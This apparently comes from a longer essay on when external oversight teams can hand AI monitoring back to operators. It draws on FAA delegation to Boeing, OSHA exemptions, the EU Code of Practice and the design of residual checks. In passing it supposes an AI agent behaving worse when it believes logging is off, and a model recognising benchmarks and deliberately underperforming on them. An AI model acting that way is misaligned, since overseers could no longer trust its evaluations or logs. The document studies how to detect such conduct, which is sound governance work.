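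The team can also be absent at random times. Suppose a remote team reads the bank's logs in 26 randomly chosen weeks of the year and ignores them in the others, without telling the bank which weeks are which. This design won't reveal whether the bank or its agent behaves worse when it believes nobody is looking, because neither can tell which weeks are monitored. The team learns only how the bank behaves when it is unsure, which may be enough if the uncertainty continues after the team has left.

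To learn how the bank behaves when it knows the team is away, the team has to announce some absences and read the logs afterwards. The team must count the failures itself, because a bank that grew careless in those weeks would also record fewer of them. It also needs many failures to make the comparison. If 30 failures occurred over equal numbers of weeks with the team present and away, chance alone would put 20 or more of them in the weeks away about 5 percent of the time. Serious failures are too rare for this method, so the team would have to compare things that happen every day, such as how long staff take to open a flagged session.

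Announced absences also have a limit, because the bank knows the team will read the logs later. Later review is therefore a decent deterrent, but only for harm that is still reversible, and only if neither the operator nor the agent can alter the logs.

For models, the team can run test sessions in which the agent has reason to believe that logging is off. If the agent splits 2 percent of large refunds in those sessions and 0.2 percent in the others, the team has strong evidence that it behaves differently when it thinks it is unobserved. Equal rates are much weaker evidence that it behaves the same, because the agent may have realised that logging was still on.

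None of these remedies shows how people behave when nobody will ever look. An operator doesn't need to prove how it would behave then, as long as some unpredictable outside checks continue permanently.

### How the FAA lets Boeing approve its own aircraft

American aviation has the longest experience with this kind of arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified companies do some of its approval work. At Boeing, a separate unit represents the FAA, although its members are Boeing employees. The FAA sets the standards, decides which tasks to delegate and audits the unit.

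Aviation regulators delegate to manufacturers partly because they can't match the manufacturers' expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. External AI teams face a similar imbalance.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. An international review in 2019 found that FAA staff had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development without key people at the FAA knowing. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight.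 The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did approval work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The FAA failed to catch Boeing's engineering mistakes mainly because the arrangement lacked candour and stability, not because of a shortage of skill. The system changed, and the people who knew didn't tell the people who had to approve it. Boeing would probably have passed a handover test that covered only its engineers' skill.

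A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do its work inside a company, and allows fines for managers who interfere with them. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furloughs.

The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, for every new 737 MAX from November 2019 and for every new 787 from February 2022. This certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It doesn't cover flaws in the design itself, such as those in MCAS.

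According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return the authority in August 2023, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for the decision. Problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. Even if all three had found no problems, the true share of inspections with problems could have been as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

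The FAA had been signing the final certificate of every new 737 MAX since 2019, but this didn't prevent a door panel from blowing out of one in flight in January 2024. The FAA then put inspectors on site to watch the assembly work and capped production, as American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* describes. An AI operator could similarly fail to prevent a problem that starts in training if it places its outsiders at the final release review.

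The next attempt went much better. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks under a limited delegation (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the agency saw "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own. It then returned full authority to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Alternating weeks are a clever test that an AI operator could copy. Aircraft from both kinds of week come off the same production line, so a large difference in findings would suggest that the people issuing the certificates were the cause. The design had weaknesses, though. Everyone knew whose week it was, Boeing had a strong incentive to be careful during the trial, and the FAA kept inspecting production throughout. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures for the findings, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the trial could have detected.

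The FAA remains at Boeing, where it will continue inspections and audits, follow trends in production quality and assess the company's safety culture. AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* adds that inspectors check whether employees feel safe reporting problems. The FAA also has to renew Boeing's delegation as a whole, and most recently did so for three years from June 2025. The agency argues that its inspectors can now spend more time finding problems earlier in production, and the door panel case suggests that it is right.

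The FAA took more than six years to return the authority it had withdrawn from Boeing for the 737 MAX. It could wait that long because the law gave that authority to the FAA. An external team at an AI company can take back authority only if its contract allows it.

### Workplaces that earn an exemption from inspection

The American workplace safety agency OSHA goes further than the FAA and exempts good performers from routine inspection. Since 1982, worksites have been able to apply to its Voluntary Protection Programs. A site needs a good safety system and an injury rate below its industry's average, and OSHA visits the site before admitting it. OSHA still inspects after a complaint, a death or a serious accident, and reassesses the best-rated sites every three to five years.

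OSHA says that the average participating site has a serious injury rate 52 percent below the industry's. Sites need a low rate to join, so the figure doesn't show that the programme made them safer or kept them safe. It also depends on injury records that the sites keep themselves, and a site that reports too many injuries may lose its exemption.

At small sites, luck also heavily affects who meets the entry requirement. Suppose a site has 50 workers in an industry with three injuries per 100 workers a year. An exactly average site would expect 4.5 injuries in three years, but it would have a 53 percent chance of recording four or fewer and appearing better than average. A site twice as dangerous would have only about a 5 percent chance. The requirement therefore keeps out most bad small sites but can't identify the excellent ones, which is why OSHA's visit matters.

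The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in 2009. The number of sites had doubled in five years to more than 2,000. OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part, and some sites had stayed in the programme after serious safety failings contributed to deaths there. OSHA had also not properly evaluated whether the programme worked.

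The best evidence that the exemption could lead to more injuries is the California study, in which injuries fell at randomly inspected workplaces. Exempt sites are probably safer than those workplaces were to begin with, so inspections may prevent fewer injuries there. OSHA could measure the exemption's effect by exempting only a random half of the sites that qualify, but nobody seems to have tried this.

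An earned exemption is reasonable, but AI operators should not repeat the agency's failure to remove sites after deaths. A contract should end the exemption automatically after a serious event, so that removal doesn't depend on someone being willing to embarrass an operator with a good reputation.

### When the EU lets a provider do without outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice sets written conditions for doing without external evaluators, which is rare in AI. A company that signs the Code must normally have independent external evaluators assess its most capable models for each *systemic risk*, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

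To use the exception for comparably safe models, the company compares the new model with a *safe reference model*. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

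This is mainly a test of stability, and a fairly strict one. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, which should stop a company from moving away from its last fully assessed model through a series of small exempt changes. But models that were on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as references, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. Some of these models may never have had a thorough outside evaluation.

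The exception also relies on the company being open and honest, but doesn't test whether it is. The company runs the benchmarks itself, and the condition covers only differences it knows about, so a company that doesn't look hard for differences will have fewer that count. A new model could also pass if it recognises the benchmarks and deliberately underperforms on them.

The Code exempts companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, a condition unrelated to safety. The company must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are so few that this exception could easily become common. The Code should at least require the company to publish whom it asked and what terms it offered, because an evaluator may refuse a job that allows only four days and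 imposes a strict gag clause.

A company that finds no evaluator before release must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, including any available reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Comparably safe models are exempt from this duty as well, which seems a mistake, since access after release is an easy way to discover that a model wasn't comparably safe.

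Companies may also ignore the Code and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

### What stays behind, and what brings the team back

At the FAA and OSHA, outsiders kept some role after the operator took over. The bank's contract should say what that role is before the team leaves. These amounts are illustrative and come to about 12 outside working days a year:

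| Residual coverage | Amount | What brings the team back |
|---|---|---|
| Random sessions from the full log | 240 a year | One serious failure that the staff missed |
| Planted cases | 30 every six months | Staff catch fewer than 23 |
| Notice of changes | Ten working days before a new model, permission or monitor | A change without notice |
| A private channel for employees | Always open | A credible report that someone hid a failure or punished a colleague for reporting one |
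| An unannounced visit | Two days a year, on a random date | The bank refuses entry or can't produce its records |

Staff who still catch 90 percent of planted cases on average would fall below the minimum of 23 less than 1 percent of the time, while staff who have slipped to 60 percent would do so about 96 percent of the time. The 240 sessions are a much weaker check. They would probably reveal a failure that affects one session in 80 but not one that affects one in 10,000, so the bank has to rely on its own monitors for failures that rare.

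The team should also return after any serious incident, whoever found it, and whenever an update resets the count for a serious failure. It doesn't have to repeat the whole handover. For example, if the bank lets the agent start handling mortgages, the team can come back to monitor mortgages and leave card refunds to the staff.

To make the right to return usable, the bank should keep the outsiders' accounts working, set aside money for perhaps ten extra days, and promise access within three working days. At least two outsiders should still know the system, and the yearly visit and the samples help them keep up that knowledge. The external team should be able to decide alone that it needs to return. The bank can dispute the reasons afterwards, just as an American nuclear plant can dispute a finding that still counts during the dispute.

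Whatever the team leaves behind must include something the operator can't predict. If the bank knows that the visit always comes in March and that the planted cases always involve double refunds, it can prepare for both without meaning to cheat.

### Should the riskiest systems ever run alone?

Some people would let any operator earn the right to run without outsiders present. Evaluators are scarce, and a team of six that stays at a well-run company can't examine a badly run one. An operator that can never run without outsiders also has less reason to improve, and its staff may start to leave the hard questions to them. Outsiders who stay for ten years become friends with the people they watch. And it seems unfair to demand evidence from an operator if no evidence could ever be enough.

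Others would keep outsiders permanently at the riskiest systems. They can point to the NRC's resident inspectors, who stay at a nuclear plant however good its record is. Littlewood and Strigini's argument supports them, because the acceptable rate of disasters is so low that no clean record could show a system meets it. Frontier developers also replace their models long before they could build up even a modest record. A company's openness can change with its chief executive or its share price. And if Brundage and colleagues are right that no audit can yet rule out serious deception, nobody could confirm that a frontier developer was trustworthy enough to run without outsiders.

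The disagreement is largely about whether evidence can keep up with the system. It can for the bank's refund agent. The bank needs to show a rate of perhaps 1 in 100,000, which takes weeks or months, and it can reverse most mistakes. Once it has shown competence, candour and stability, the team should leave the site because its people are needed elsewhere. The hospital is in between. Its clean record accumulates slowly and some of its mistakes kill people, so it should keep remote monitoring until it can pool its record with those of other hospitals that use the same version in the same way.

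Outsiders should stay where coding agents work inside a frontier developer, because the evidence that the operator can manage alone can't be kept up to date. Six outsiders at 600,000 dollars each cost 3.6 million dollars a year. If the agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a 10-billion-dollar disaster, the team pays for itself by reducing that chance by a little over a third. That is a large reduction for six people to achieve, but the worst cases would probably cost more than 10 billion dollars, and the team's findings also help with smaller problems.

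The team can change in size and examine some things more closely than others. It could match its access to the size of each update, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for tests before release. Its members should also rotate, which would address the worry about friendship better than withdrawing the whole team.

The case for keeping outsiders present permanently could weaken if evaluators learned to read a model's intentions reliably from its internals, because they could then check a new model directly instead of waiting for rare events. They would still need someone inside the company to confirm that the model they examined was the one the company was using.
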